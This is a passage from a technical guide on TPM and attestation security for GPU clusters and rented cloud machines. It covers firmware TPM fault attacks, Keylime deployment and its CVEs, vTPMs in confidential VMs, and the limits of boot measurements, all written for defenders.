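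The attack worked on three Ryzen machines with Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. Earlier work had used the same voltage fault on EPYC server processors, but Jacob and colleagues did not test a firmware TPM on those processors. No update can fix the affected chips, because the flaw is in the hardware and its permanent start-up code. The researchers expected a fix no earlier than the next processor generation. Intel had already added circuits to detect such faults.

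The tests also showed that a PIN gives less protection once the TPM is compromised. Windows uses the PIN to encrypt the disk key a second time, so an attacker still has to guess the PIN, but can make around 1,000 attempts per second on one GPU. An intact TPM allows only one attempt every ten minutes after too many failures.

| PIN or password | TPM broken | TPM intact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
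| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

These estimates assume that people choose predictable PINs. The four-digit estimate is based on only about 512 guesses, which gives the half second in the table.

systemd's tool at the time left the PIN check entirely to the TPM, so a broken TPM made the PIN irrelevant. Jacob and colleagues proposed that systemd include the PIN in the disk passphrase. The same reasoning applies to a key split between the TPM and a key server. The server's half has to be part of the encryption key, not merely a permission that the TPM checks.

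### Which TPM suits a data centre

| Type | Bus reading | Resetting the chip separately | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete chip | Possible without encrypted sessions | Possible with hardware access | Exposed connection |
| Firmware TPM | No exposed bus | No separate chip to reset | A flaw in its host processor exposes everything |
| Integrated in the processor package | Requires opening the package | Also requires opening the package | Fewer published tests |

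Lacko and Švenda give Microsoft's Pluton as an example of an integrated TPM. Integrated TPMs have the most attractive physical design of the three types, but an operator has to check whether the chosen server model offers one.

Jacob and colleagues generally prefer discrete TPMs, because nobody had extracted the complete contents of one. They make an exception for disks that unlock with the TPM alone, since reading a discrete TPM's bus is easier than injecting voltage faults. They also doubt that discrete TPMs are practical for encrypting server disks, because someone would have to enter a PIN at each restart. Encrypted sessions and a key server remove much of this objection, because the sessions protect the bus and the server supplies an outside secret in place of the PIN.

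For most clusters, a discrete TPM in a locked rack is therefore a reasonable choice if the operator encrypts its sessions and keeps the valuable keys on a server. A firmware TPM is acceptable on a processor without known flaws of this kind, but the operator should treat the security processor's updates as TPM updates. Old EPYC servers with firmware TPMs deserve more suspicion because Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor of an EPYC 7003 without voltage equipment.

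The defences cover different attacks:

| Attack | Encrypted session | PIN | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted disk | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Reading the bus | Yes | Yes, if the thief does not know the PIN | Yes |
| Resetting a discrete TPM | No | Protects the disk key but not quotes | Yes |
| Timing leaks | No | No | No, only a firmware fix |
| Voltage faults | No | Only if the PIN is part of the encryption | Yes |

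Physical security has to cover delivery vans, storage and repair depots as well as the machine room, because a processor looks normal when it comes back even if someone has extracted its secret. Before a node leaves the building, the operator should erase its disks' key slots, clear its TPM and revoke its keys at the server. After a repair outside the operator's control, replacing the TPM is safer than putting new keys in the old one. For a firmware TPM on a vulnerable AMD chip, that means replacing the processor.

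## Running attestation across thousands of GPU nodes

The key server in the previous section releases a disk key only after a verifier accepts the node. On a large cluster, one verification service may check thousands of nodes, and a single missing reference value can keep hundreds of healthy nodes from running jobs.

### How Keylime is organised

*PRA-TLS* (2026) divides Keylime into four components. The agent runs on each node and collects logs and TPM quotes. The registrar stores each node's ID, endorsement key and attestation key. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy, which contains reference values and rules for applying them. The tenant is a command-line tool that administrators use to add nodes and assign policies. When a node fails this check, the verifier sends a revocation notice that other systems can act on. In a test by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, cutting a failed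 server's encrypted connections to its neighbours took about three seconds.

According to the project's manual (Keylime, 2026), Keylime's default measured boot policy, "accept-all", does not compare log entries with reference values, so a node with an unknown boot loader would pass. Operators have to write or adapt their own policy, which they can then store under a name and assign to a group of nodes.

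Keylime can collect evidence in two ways. In the older "pull" model, the verifier contacts each node, by default every two seconds. In the "push" model, each node contacts the verifier, by default every 60 seconds, so the node needs no open network port. The push model was still experimental in June 2026, and a single verifier cannot use both models.

Two default settings could cause trouble in a large push deployment:

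- The verifier marks a node as failed if no evidence arrives within five times its `quote_interval` setting. The default of 2 seconds allows 10 seconds, but the node reports only every 60, so healthy nodes would time out. A value of 30 allows 150 seconds, enough for one missed report.
- The verifier accepts 50 new sessions a minute from one network address. If 4,000 nodes reach it through a shared address, opening all their sessions takes 80 minutes.

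### Other deployments

In July 2021, Peters and Almasi, of Red Hat and IBM, reported that IBM Cloud was using Keylime for measured boot attestation, partly to meet regulatory requirements. Hardware had to pass attestation before it could run customer workloads, and nodes that later failed were removed from the pool. IBM planned to extend the system to its entire cloud, but the announcement did not include the number of nodes or how often they failed.

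Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) and Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describe the attestation systems the two companies built on their own. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* covers the Infra Controller (NICo), software for managing physical servers in AI clusters that several tenants share.

| System | When it checks a machine | Source of the expected state | After a failure |
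|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Cloud (2021) | Before customer workloads, then continuously | Keylime policy | The node leaves the customer pool |
| Google | At several points, including just before scheduling work | A signed policy for each machine | Automation reinstalls the system |
| Azure | Before the host handles customer data | A central attestation policy | The host stays isolated until staff have investigated |
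| NICo | When a server joins, and after a tenant releases it | Earlier boots that an administrator or rule approved | The node gets no certificates and tries again every minute |

Google's system covers the most hardware. A machine may have one root of trust for its main processor and another for a network card, and the verifier requests signed measurements from each. The BMC relays the messages but cannot forge the signatures. NICo relies on the host's TPM, so it does not cover BlueField cards, which have no TPM, or other firmware outside UEFI. It also checks only the image it starts between tenants, so a tenant needs a separate verifier to find out what the node booted afterwards.

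Supercomputer operators have published less about boot attestation. HPE describes using SPIRE, which issues identities to machines and programs, to manage Cray systems with tens of thousands of compute nodes. This suggests that issuing credentials at that scale is practical. But SPIRE can identify machines with or without a TPM, so its use alone does not show that the nodes attest their boot state.

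### Where reference values come from

A verifier needs to know which hashes are acceptable, and it can get them from three places.

Hardware vendors publish signed lists of measurements for some products, but these lists have gaps. For the TPM on its networking devices, NVIDIA (2025) supplies reference measurements for PCR 0 and PCR 7 but not for PCRs 1 to 6, including PCR 4, which records the boot loader. The operator also has to remove versions with known flaws from a vendor's list.

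The operator's build system is the best source of reference values for the UKI and root image, because nobody has to trust a running node to obtain them. But an attacker who controls the build system can produce a malicious image and a matching reference value, and every node that starts the image will pass attestation. The build system also usually cannot supply hashes for the server maker's firmware.

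The remaining option is to start a server once, assume it is clean, and record its log. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* describes creating the policy this way, from the current log of the machine that Keylime will monitor. If somebody had already tampered with that machine, Keylime would accept the tampered state as valid. Recording the log on a server whose firmware the operator has just reinstalled reduces the risk. Comparing servers from different deliveries helps too, though it would not reveal a change the factory made to all of them.

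NICo also trusts the first boot, and one mistake there can affect many servers. NICo groups servers into profiles by vendor, product and BIOS version, and applies each set of approved values, or "bundle", to a whole profile. If an administrator approves a report from a compromised server, other servers with the same profile and the same malicious boot loader will also pass.

By default, new servers wait until an administrator has approved a bundle. This conflicts with a design principle in NVIDIA's overview of NICo, that servers should become ready without human intervention. Operators can avoid this wait by setting NICo to approve every report automatically. NVIDIA's sample command for this creates bundles from PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6, and the guide advises caution because such a rule enforces no particular values. In the guide's sample log from a Dell server, PCRs 3 and 6 contain only separators,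 and PCR 5 records only the handover to the operating system. Bundles made from these registers would therefore be a poor basis for later enforcement, because they would not detect a new boot loader.

For most clusters, it works best to take the firmware's reference values from the vendor where they exist, the UKI's from the build system, and the rest from a trusted first boot. Recording the source of each value helps staff know which ones to recheck if a build server or a delivery turns out to be compromised.

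### 120 combinations or 19 values

Suppose a cluster has 12 approved firmware builds, five kernels and two versions of an option ROM, each measured into a different register. A node can have any firmware with any kernel and any ROM, which gives

12 × 5 × 2 = 120

possible sets of register values. A verifier that stores complete sets, as NICo does in its bundles, may need all 120. A verifier that reads the event log needs only the individual hashes:

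12 + 5 + 2 = 19.

A thirteenth firmware build adds ten combinations to the first list and one hash to the second.

Checking each register against its own list would also need only 19 values here, but that stops working when one register records several things. If a server has eight network cards and the firmware measures each card's ROM into PCR 2, a half-finished update can leave each card with either the old or the new ROM, so the register can have 2⁸ = 256 values. PCR 1 is worse because it includes network card addresses, so 4,000 nodes that boot over the network would have 4,000 correct values. The Keylime project considers whole-register comparison unfeasible on large, mixed clusters partly for this reason.

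The shorter list accepts all 120 combinations, including untested ones and ones the operator wants to phase out. A rule can exclude these, for example by accepting the newest kernel only with the three newest firmware builds.

### What the checks cost

Published measurements come from tests, not from production GPU clusters. In 2016, Schear and colleagues ran Keylime with a physical TPM. They also ran it with emulated TPMs that answered immediately, to find the verifier's limit. *CCxTrust* (2024) simulated requests from more than 10,000 nodes to an attestation server. *TPM-Attest* (2026) timed a desktop computer with an Intel firmware TPM.

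| Test | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schear and colleagues | Creating a quote in a physical TPM | 725 ms |
| Schear and colleagues | Checking one quote | 4.64 ms |
| Schear and colleagues | Maximum rate of one server, emulated TPMs | About 2,500 quotes per second |
| *CCxTrust* | Simultaneous requests, simulated nodes | At most 1.2 seconds each |
| *CCxTrust* | Verification alone | Under 0.3 ms on average |
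| *TPM-Attest* | Creating a quote in a firmware TPM | 2.10 seconds |
| *TPM-Attest* | Network and server check | 0.70 seconds |

The rest of this calculation is an estimate. If 4,000 nodes each send a quote every 60 seconds, the verifier receives about 67 quotes per second. Checking each one takes 4.64 milliseconds, so the checks use about a third of one core. If each node also sends a 64 KB boot log with every quote, the verifier receives about 4.3 MB of logs per second. Replaying the logs, applying the policy and writing to a database add to the load, but a single server should be able to handle it.

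Keylime's two-second default for the pull model is much more demanding. With 4,000 nodes, it requires up to 2,000 checks per second, close to the maximum that Schear and colleagues reached without waiting for real TPMs. A TPM that needs 2.10 seconds per quote could not keep up, but at a 60-second interval it would spend only 3.5% of its time producing quotes.

The verifier should be near the cluster. In another test by Schear and colleagues, with 250 nodes, the rate fell from 937 quotes per second at a network delay of 4 milliseconds to 141 at 150 milliseconds. The lower rate is still twice the estimated load, but it leaves less spare capacity for a restart of the whole cluster.

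Staff time probably costs more than hardware. Suppose a cluster has 4,000 healthy nodes, each node has one admission check a day, and 0.1% of those checks fail. An engineer who needs 15 minutes per failure would spend an hour a day on the four false failures. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM publish neither failure rates nor staffing costs in their accounts of these systems, so operators have to measure both themselves.

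### False failures when a large job starts

A 0.1% rate of false attestation failures is harmless for one node, but a job that needs 1,024 nodes at once has about a 64% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.999^1024), assuming failures are independent. With eight GPUs per node, a ten-minute wait for a replacement wastes about 1,365 GPU-hours.

Spare nodes reduce this risk quickly. The table assumes that the spares go through the same check:

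| Spare nodes | Chance of too few healthy nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

Spares must receive the same updates as other nodes and have recently passed attestation, or they may fail when a job needs them. Checking nodes as they return to the pool also helps, because staff can deal with most failures before a job is waiting.

A second attempt will usually succeed if the first failed because a network message was lost. Keylime's pull model tries up to five times by default. Retrying does not help when a reference value is missing, because the same failure recurs every time.

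Failures are also not fully independent. Google attributes most of its attestation failures to bugs in software rollouts, which can affect many machines at once. Four spares cannot replace 500 nodes that fail attestation because an update changed their boot loader and nobody gave the verifier the new hash. Operators have to catch that problem during the rollout.

### Blocking, alerting and quarantine

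Before a job starts, it is usually right to block a node that fails attestation, since it holds no model weights yet and a spare can replace it. During a job, removing one node may stop all the others. At one check per minute, 4,000 nodes produce 5.76 million checks a day, so one false failure per million would interrupt work about six times a day.

The boot log should not gain new boot programs while a node is running, so a failure during a job usually has another cause. The response can depend on what that is:

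| Finding | Before a job | During a job |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature, or a log that does not match the quote | Block and investigate | Isolate the node and revoke its credentials |
| Unknown firmware or boot program | Block | Isolate, and find out why the node was admitted |
| A version that the operator has just withdrawn | Block until updated | Replace the node at the next checkpoint, sooner if attackers are using the flaw |
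| No answer | Retry, then use a spare | Alert and retry, then isolate if the node stays silent |

A new deployment can start by only sending alerts when a node fails attestation, which gives staff time to find missing reference values without stopping work. This mode also lets compromised nodes join the cluster, so the operator should set a date for switching to blocking and keep the most valuable weights off the cluster until then.

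When a machine fails attestation, Google's repair system first tries to reinstall the operating system automatically, and the machine gets no customer jobs until it passes. Microsoft blocks all communication with the host and repairs it only after an investigation. Google's approach returns healthy machines to work sooner, but it preserves less evidence of an attack, and reinstalling leaves altered firmware in place.

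When a node fails attestation, automation can save the quote and logs, reinstall the node once and test it again. If the node fails a second time, or the logs record unknown firmware, it stays in quarantine for a person to examine. A quarantined node should be able to reach the verifier and the repair system but no other nodes.

### Firmware rollouts and repaired parts

A firmware update changes correct measurements on purpose, so the verifier has to accept the old and new versions for a while. A cautious rollout could work like this:

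1. Install the new firmware on one isolated server, compare its log with the old one, and add the new hashes to the policy without removing any.
2. Test the changed policy on evidence that the fleet has already sent. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing attestation records and replaying them later, including for such "what if" tests. This would reveal an old value that somebody had deleted by mistake.
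3. Update 40 nodes. At a false failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of two or more false failures among them is less than one in 1,000, so two failures are a good reason to stop.
4. Continue in larger batches. Google stops a rollout automatically when attestation failures rise, and then either reverses it or releases a fix.
5. Remove the old hashes by a fixed date. Nodes that were away for repair will fail when they return and need the update before they can leave quarantine.

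The update closes the security hole only after the last step, because until then an attacker can restore the old firmware and still pass attestation. Google gets a similar effect by issuing new sealed credentials with each kernel or firmware fix and revoking the old ones. The same update sequence works for certificate changes such as those of 2026, which alter PCR 7.

Automatic updates on individual nodes should be off. *PRA-TLS* cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused false failures in Keylime's file checks.

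Repairs need a similar link between the maintenance records and the verifier. When somebody replaces a part in a Google machine, the management system updates its hardware record and generates a new signed policy for the machine. In NICo, a new part may leave the server waiting for approval. The administrator can run a command to find the closest existing bundle, see which registers differ, and look up the repair ticket. An attacker who can create tickets could use one to explain a malicious change, so the new part's hash should also match one from another server or from the vendor.

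### When the verifier is unavailable

During a verifier outage, the cluster can keep working only until its credentials expire. A two-hour outage stops all work if credentials last one hour. Extending them to 24 hours keeps the cluster running through that outage, but a compromised node may then keep its access for up to a day unless the operator can revoke it separately.

To reduce the number of services that must work during an attestation check, Google stores each machine's signed policy on the machine itself, where the verifier can fetch it. The verifier keeps the public keys and a list of revoked policies on its own disk. A compromised machine cannot alter its policy without invalidating the signature, and the verifier uses the revocation list to reject old policies. However, a new revocation takes a short time to reach every verifier.

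Keylime stores its records in a local SQLite database by default. A large cluster should use one of the supported database servers instead, with a backup, so that another verifier can take over. Switching to "accept-all" during an outage would be a mistake, because an attacker could cause the outage to get a node admitted. An emergency procedure can instead let two people approve named nodes for a few hours.

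Automated repair also needs a limit for mass failures. If a network switch fails and 1,000 nodes stop answering, the repair system should call an engineer instead of reinstalling them all. Retries also add load. If a bad policy makes 4,000 NICo servers fail attestation, their retries alone amount to 67 requests per second, as many as the routine checks in the earlier estimate.

### The verifier as a target

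An attacker who can change the reference values can add the hash of their own boot loader and pass attestation without forging a quote. They can also delete the correct hashes and lock every node out. Red Hat notes that attestation is no more trustworthy than its policy, and leaves protecting the policy to the operator.

Keylime itself had three identity and authentication flaws between November 2025 and May 2026:

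- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13609* (2025), with a severity of 8.2 out of 10, describes a flaw in the registrar. An attacker could register a different TPM under an existing node's ID, which replaced the real node's keys and let the attacker impersonate it.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026) covers versions 7.12.0 to 7.13.0, in which the registrar made client certificates optional. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709*, anyone who could reach its HTTPS port could list or delete nodes and retrieve TPM data. Red Hat rated the flaw critical.
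- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6420* (2026), with a severity of 6.3, affects only the push model. The verifier used a fixed challenge instead of a random one, so an attacker with root on a node could collect valid quotes and replay them after compromising the system. SUSE's *CVE-2026-6420* lists the problem as resolved.

None of these flaws was in the TPM. An independent inventory of endorsement keys helps against the first flaw because it lets the operator see that a node's key has changed. The registrar's flaws are a good reason to put it behind a firewall, although new nodes still have to reach its registration port.

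Configuration mistakes can have similar effects. Keylime's manual warns operators never to give nodes client certificates from the certificate authority that the verifier trusts for administrators. A node with one could connect as an administrator and change its own policy. ESI's installation guide tells operators to turn off the endorsement certificate requirement if their TPMs have no certificates. That may be necessary on old hardware, but it also lets a software TPM enrol unless somebody checks each key against the inventory.

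The verifier and registrar should run on dedicated machines outside the GPU cluster, so that root access on a node doesn't give access to them. Each administrator needs a separate certificate, and changes to reference values should require a second person's approval. Attestation results should be copied to a system that the verifier's administrators cannot edit. Staff can regularly repeat the spare-node tests from the provisioning design.

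## Attesting rented virtual machines

A tenant who rents a virtual machine cannot inspect the physical server or record which TPM is in it, as an operator that owns its servers can. The provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, supplies the UEFI firmware and usually the TPM. This virtual TPM (vTPM) accepts the same commands as a TPM chip and signs quotes in the same format, but whoever controls the hypervisor could make it report any register values.

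A quote from an ordinary vTPM therefore proves the boot state only to a tenant that trusts the provider. It can still reveal a bootkit that an intruder installed inside the virtual machine, or an outdated image that the tenant's staff started by mistake. A tenant that runs its own verifier controls the policy, but the evidence still comes from the provider.

### Google, Microsoft and AWS compared

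| | Google Shielded VM | Azure Trusted Launch | AWS NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the signing key | Google | Microsoft's overview names no issuer | AWS |
| Firmware measurement | Firmware version and type of memory encryption | Part of the measured boot chain | Constant values |
| Where the baseline comes from | The machine's first boot | A "trusted baseline" in Defender for Cloud | A hash computed when the tenant builds the image |
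| Tenant's own Secure Boot keys | Yes, in a custom image | Yes, in a custom image | Yes |
| GPU machines | No exclusions listed for virtual machines | NC, ND and NV families, except two A100 series | P5 to P6e-GB200, and G4dn to G7e |

Google Cloud's *Retrieving endorsement key* describes how a tenant can fetch the endorsement key of a machine's vTPM through Google's own interface. For confidential machines that use AMD's older SEV, Google's certificate authority also issues a certificate for the attestation key, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*.

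According to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*, the monitoring service takes its baseline from the first boot and compares later boots with it. On Linux it compares only PCRs 4 and 7. GRUB records the kernel command line and initial file system in PCRs 8 and 9, so a change to either would probably cause no alert. Tenants who need to detect such changes have to request a quote and check those registers themselves. The baseline also needs protection, because anyone with permission to update it can reset it to match the latest boot. An attacker with a stolen cloud administrator account could approve their own boot loader this way.

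Azure checks the boot log after each start and periodically afterwards if the tenant has installed an extension for this. Microsoft's *Trusted Launch* states that attestation fails if Secure Boot is off. It also says to disable Secure Boot when installing NVIDIA's CUDA driver on any Linux distribution except Ubuntu. A tenant who does this on a Red Hat machine will have working GPUs, but attestation will fail every time. The tenant can avoid this by signing the driver and adding the certificate to db. Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Azure with Secure Boot* confirms that Azure accepts custom certificates when a tenant registers a new image version in Azure Compute Gallery.

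Google Cloud accepts custom keys in a similar way, but its *Creating custom shielded images* warns that they replace the default lists. A tenant who supplies a dbx with a single entry of its own therefore loses Microsoft's revocations.

AWS's system gives the tenant the most control over reference values. According to AWS (2025), before September 2025 customers could configure a machine to keep out their own administrators but could not verify that a running machine was configured that way. They can now build an "attestable" image whose boot file contains hashes of everything it may load, so one measurement covers the whole system. AWS's key service can then restrict a key to machines that report this measurement.

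AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists the registers to check. PCR 4 covers the boot file, and PCR 12 covers the command line passed to it. A policy can instead check PCR 7, which stays the same when the tenant signs a new image with the same certificate, but then old images signed with that certificate also pass. AWS keeps PCRs 0 and 1 constant so that it can update its early boot code without breaking customers' policies. A tenant therefore can't tell from the quote which firmware version ran.

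AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that a lasting change to the running system alters its measurement at the next restart, so the key service will refuse the system. Updating a driver therefore requires building a new image.

Before version 1.1.0, AWS's measurement tool left PCR 12 out of its output, according to a security advisory reproduced by Miggo. A tenant who copied the output into a key policy was not checking the command line, so an altered command line could have passed. Version 1.1.0 adds PCR 12 with a value of zero, meaning that nobody passed a command line from outside the image. Tenants with older policies have to add PCR 12 by hand.

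A verifier outside AWS can also check the evidence. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives the fingerprint of the root certificate and describes optional fields for a nonce and a public key. The public key lets a key server outside AWS use the attested key release described earlier.

Support on GPU machines depends on the exact machine type. Azure does not currently support Trusted Launch on its NDasrA100_v4 and NDm_A100_v4 series. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with H100, B200, B300 and GB200 GPUs, but not the A100-based P4 machines. AWS offers no preconfigured Linux images for NitroTPM, so the tenant has to prepare one.

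### Rented physical servers and the previous tenant

A rented physical ("bare-metal") server has no provider hypervisor beneath the tenant's system, but it may not give the tenant a usable TPM. NitroTPM works only on virtual machines, and Google supports Shielded VM on only two bare-metal types, A4X and C4A.

The server may also have had another tenant last week, who had root and could have left several things behind.

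| What may remain | How the new tenant could detect it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or downgraded UEFI firmware | PCR 0, if the altered code did not run before the first measurement | Reinstalling through a path the host does not control |
| Extra Secure Boot keys | PCR 7 and a reading of the four lists | Restoring the lists |
| Altered BMC firmware or an extra BMC account | Usually not from the TPM | A reset and reinstallation by the provider |
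| Altered GPU or network card firmware | PCR 2 on some servers | Reinstalling the card's firmware |
| A TPM owner password or stored keys | Querying the TPM | Clearing the TPM |

The new tenant needs reference values from the server maker or the provider, since trusting the measurements from the first boot is riskier here than on a new server. Comparing several servers also helps less, because one earlier customer may have rented all of them.

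Only the provider can do some of this cleaning, particularly on the BMC, which tenants normally cannot reach. Bolted and NVIDIA's NICo both check servers between tenants, so a tenant can reasonably ask its provider to do a similar check and share the result for each server. The tenant also needs a signed list of the servers' endorsement keys, or it cannot connect a quote to a machine in the provider's building.

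### Moving the vTPM out of the host's reach

Confidential virtual machines are designed for tenants who do not want to trust the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, keeps the hypervisor from reading it, and signs a report of what was loaded at launch. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

A "confidential" machine can still have an ordinary vTPM run by the provider. Google Cloud describes three arrangements:

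| Technology | What records the firmware | What records the boot loader and kernel |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Google's vTPM | Google's vTPM |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security processor | Google's vTPM |
| Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | Intel's TDX module |

On SEV-SNP, an attacker who controlled Google's host could therefore falsify the kernel's measurement while AMD's signed report remained genuine. Google also supplies the firmware measured in that report. Tenants can check that Google signed it, but the signature does not show what the firmware does.

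A better design runs the vTPM inside the confidential machine. SEV-SNP divides the guest into privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful. A small service module at level 0 contains the vTPM, and Linux runs at a less privileged level. The hypervisor can't read the vTPM's memory, and an intruder with root in Linux can change its registers only by extending them. To link the two kinds of evidence, the module puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in the report that AMD's processor signs. The verifier checks AMD's signature before accepting quotes from that vTPM.

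An "ephemeral" vTPM creates new keys at each start and saves nothing. The provider therefore has no stored TPM state to copy or roll back, and the tenant needs no certificate from the provider for the vTPM. But a key sealed before a restart is lost, so the disk key has to come from a key server after attestation.

Slides from FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference, list an ephemeral TPM for the cloud provider Sakura, whose guests run Linux at level 2. On AWS and Google, Linux runs at level 0, which leaves no higher level inside the guest to protect a vTPM. Azure puts its own software layer, called a paravisor, beneath Linux inside the confidential machine. Rezabek and colleagues note that Azure's earlier paravisor was not open source, so tenants could not build it themselves and compare the hash.

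A vTPM inside the guest still depends on the processor maker and its firmware, so Shen and Qin's attack on SEV-SNP reports would undermine it too. The host can also stop the machine at any time, and may learn something about its data from memory access patterns and timing.

The weights also have to be loaded into GPU memory, which the processor's protection doesn't cover. According to Microsoft, Azure's confidential H100 machine has one GPU with 94 GB of memory. That is too little for training a large model, so a tenant who needs eight or more GPUs should ask whether the provider offers a confidential machine of that size.

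Confidential machines are also harder to maintain. Azure's disk encryption for them depends on PCR 7, which changes when the Secure Boot lists change. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026) therefore tells tenants not to install the 2023 certificates by hand on Linux confidential machines created before April 2024, but to recreate those machines instead. Tenants also need to check old snapshots and images.

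### CVE-2025-2296: direct boot without a signature check

Virtual machines, unlike physical servers, can start by "direct kernel boot", in which the hypervisor passes a kernel straight to the virtual firmware without using a boot loader on the disk. This is convenient for starting many identical machines, but the firmware still has to check the kernel's signature.

A flaw in TianoCore's EDK II firmware for virtual machines could let an unverified kernel bypass Secure Boot in direct boot mode. CIRCL's *Un-verified kernel bypass Secure Boot mechanism in direct boot mode* (2025) rates its severity at 8.4 out of 10 and records no known attacks. The flaw affects releases before edk2-stable202502. TianoCore published it on 9 December 2025, about ten months after that release, and Red Hat still listed some products as affected in November 2026.

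The flaw matters little on an ordinary rented machine, where whoever controls the hypervisor could replace the firmware anyway. It is more serious for a confidential virtual machine, because the tenant relies on the firmware to refuse a kernel supplied by a hostile host. It also matters to a tenant who rents a physical server and runs virtual machines on it, and who can test the firmware by direct-booting an unsigned kernel with Secure Boot on. As with the UEFI Shell flaw, a verifier should check the hash of what ran, not only the Secure Boot setting.

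### Proving that the machine is in a data centre

A confidential machine's report shows that the processor is genuine and what software is on it, but not where it is. Location matters because Intel's and AMD's designs are not meant to protect against active tampering with the memory connection. Researchers have built devices that do this for under $1,000. Someone who owns a suitable server could run a tenant's confidential machine at home, attack its memory and still present valid reports.

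In October 2025, Rezabek and colleagues published a protocol that adds evidence from a TPM in a known data centre. They trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and issue correct TPM certificates, arguing that the provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. They do not trust the host's software, and they assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, any vTPM and the network but has no physical access to the hardware.

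The main threat is a form of the relay attack described earlier. The attacker runs the confidential machine on their own hardware and forwards the TPM requests to an honest cloud server, so that each piece of evidence is genuine but they come from different places. The full protocol, for a rented physical server with Intel processors, works as follows:

1. Intel TXT measures the hypervisor and the vTPM program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM. The provider has certified that TPM's endorsement key.
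2. The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while PCRs 17 and 18 have the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of its public half.
3. The confidential machine puts the same hash in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonces and the hash. It also checks that the TPM's boot measurements agree with those in the TDX report.

If the attacker alters the host's software, PCRs 17 and 18 change and the key stops working. If they substitute another vTPM's key, the hash in the TDX report does not match. The paper includes a formal proof that the protocol ties the confidential machine to the certified server, under the assumptions above.

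Matching measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem because, as the paper acknowledges, two servers with identical software report identical values. The guarantee therefore seems to depend on the measured host software preventing a machine elsewhere from using its vTPM. A signed list of the provider's processors would be a useful second check. Intel's scheme for this identifies a processor's owner but not the software on the host.

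On an ordinary rented confidential virtual machine, the provider runs the vTPM and certifies its key, so the result can be trusted only if the provider does both honestly. The protocol also does not yet suit SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measurements made after launch.

The tests ran each operation 500 times. A vTPM quote took about 0.3 seconds and a physical TPM quote about 0.55 seconds. A TDX report took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on a separately configured physical server, and comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. The paper gives a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. The slower figures add up to about 1.9 seconds, which is still negligible for a check before a job. The tests did not include GPUs or a cluster. Of the five providers the paper compares, only Google fully supported both the virtual and the physical version.

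### Questions to settle before uploading weights

1. Which measurements does the processor sign, and which come from the provider's software? If the kernel's measurement comes from the provider, the tenant should upload only weights it would trust the provider's administrators with.
2. Who certifies the key that signs the evidence, and how does the certificate or the provider's interface connect it to this particular machine?
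3. Can the tenant use its own verifier and reference values? Intel (2025), for example, offers a service that checks vTPM evidence from Azure's TDX machines.
4. Does the policy cover the command line, the initial file system and the root image, or only the boot loader?
5. Will the provider announce firmware changes that the registers do not show?
6. Does the GPU driver load with Secure Boot on, using this machine type and this Linux distribution?
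7. Who can change the baseline, the image or the key policy, and does a change need a second person?
8. What protects the weights in GPU memory and on the connection to it?
9. On a physical server, what does the provider reinstall between tenants, and who can log in to the BMC?
10. When the contract ends, who erases the drives and snapshots, and can the tenant revoke the keys first?

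## Covering the time after boot

During a long training run, a node can go weeks without a restart. The TPM signs a fresh quote whenever the verifier asks for one, but most of the PCR values in it date from the last boot. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel, the contents of memory change, but no component extends a PCR to record this.

### A compromised node that keeps passing

Suppose a node boots cleanly and an intruder breaks into it ten days later.

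| Day | On the node | In the quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The approved firmware, UKI and GPU driver start, and the node receives its credentials | Expected PCR values, reset counter at 41 |
| 10 | A user escapes from a container and takes control of the kernel | No change |
| 11 | The intruder copies model weights out of memory | No change |
| 30 | The intruder still has access | Expected PCR values, reset counter at 41 |

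At one quote per minute, the node passes 28,800 checks between day 10 and day 30. Every signature is genuine and every nonce is fresh, so checking the boot registers more often would not help. DRTM has the same limit because it measures the kernel only at launch.

A careful intruder leaves nothing on the disk that the next boot would reveal, and breaks in again through the same flaw after a restart.

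The boot registers leave out several things:

| Not covered | Reason | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the kernel and running programs | Boot components hash files as they load them | Periodic checks of kernel memory |
| Scripts, such as a Python training script | They start after the boot measurements end | IMA, if the interpreter cooperates |
| Configuration that services read later | The same | IMA rules for files that root reads |
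| The BMC | It is a separate computer with its own firmware | The BMC's own root of trust |
| Most firmware inside GPUs and network cards | The host usually measures only the option ROM | Signed measurements from the card |

ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* explains that a hash of the kernel file is weak evidence of how the kernel behaves weeks later, because that behavior also depends on the data structures the kernel has built in memory and on which part of memory the processor is executing.

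### How IMA records files after boot

IMA, the Linux subsystem behind PCR 10, dates from 2004 and continues the measurements into normal operation. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes three functions: measurement, appraisal and audit. A policy determines which files each of them applies to. Measurement works as follows:

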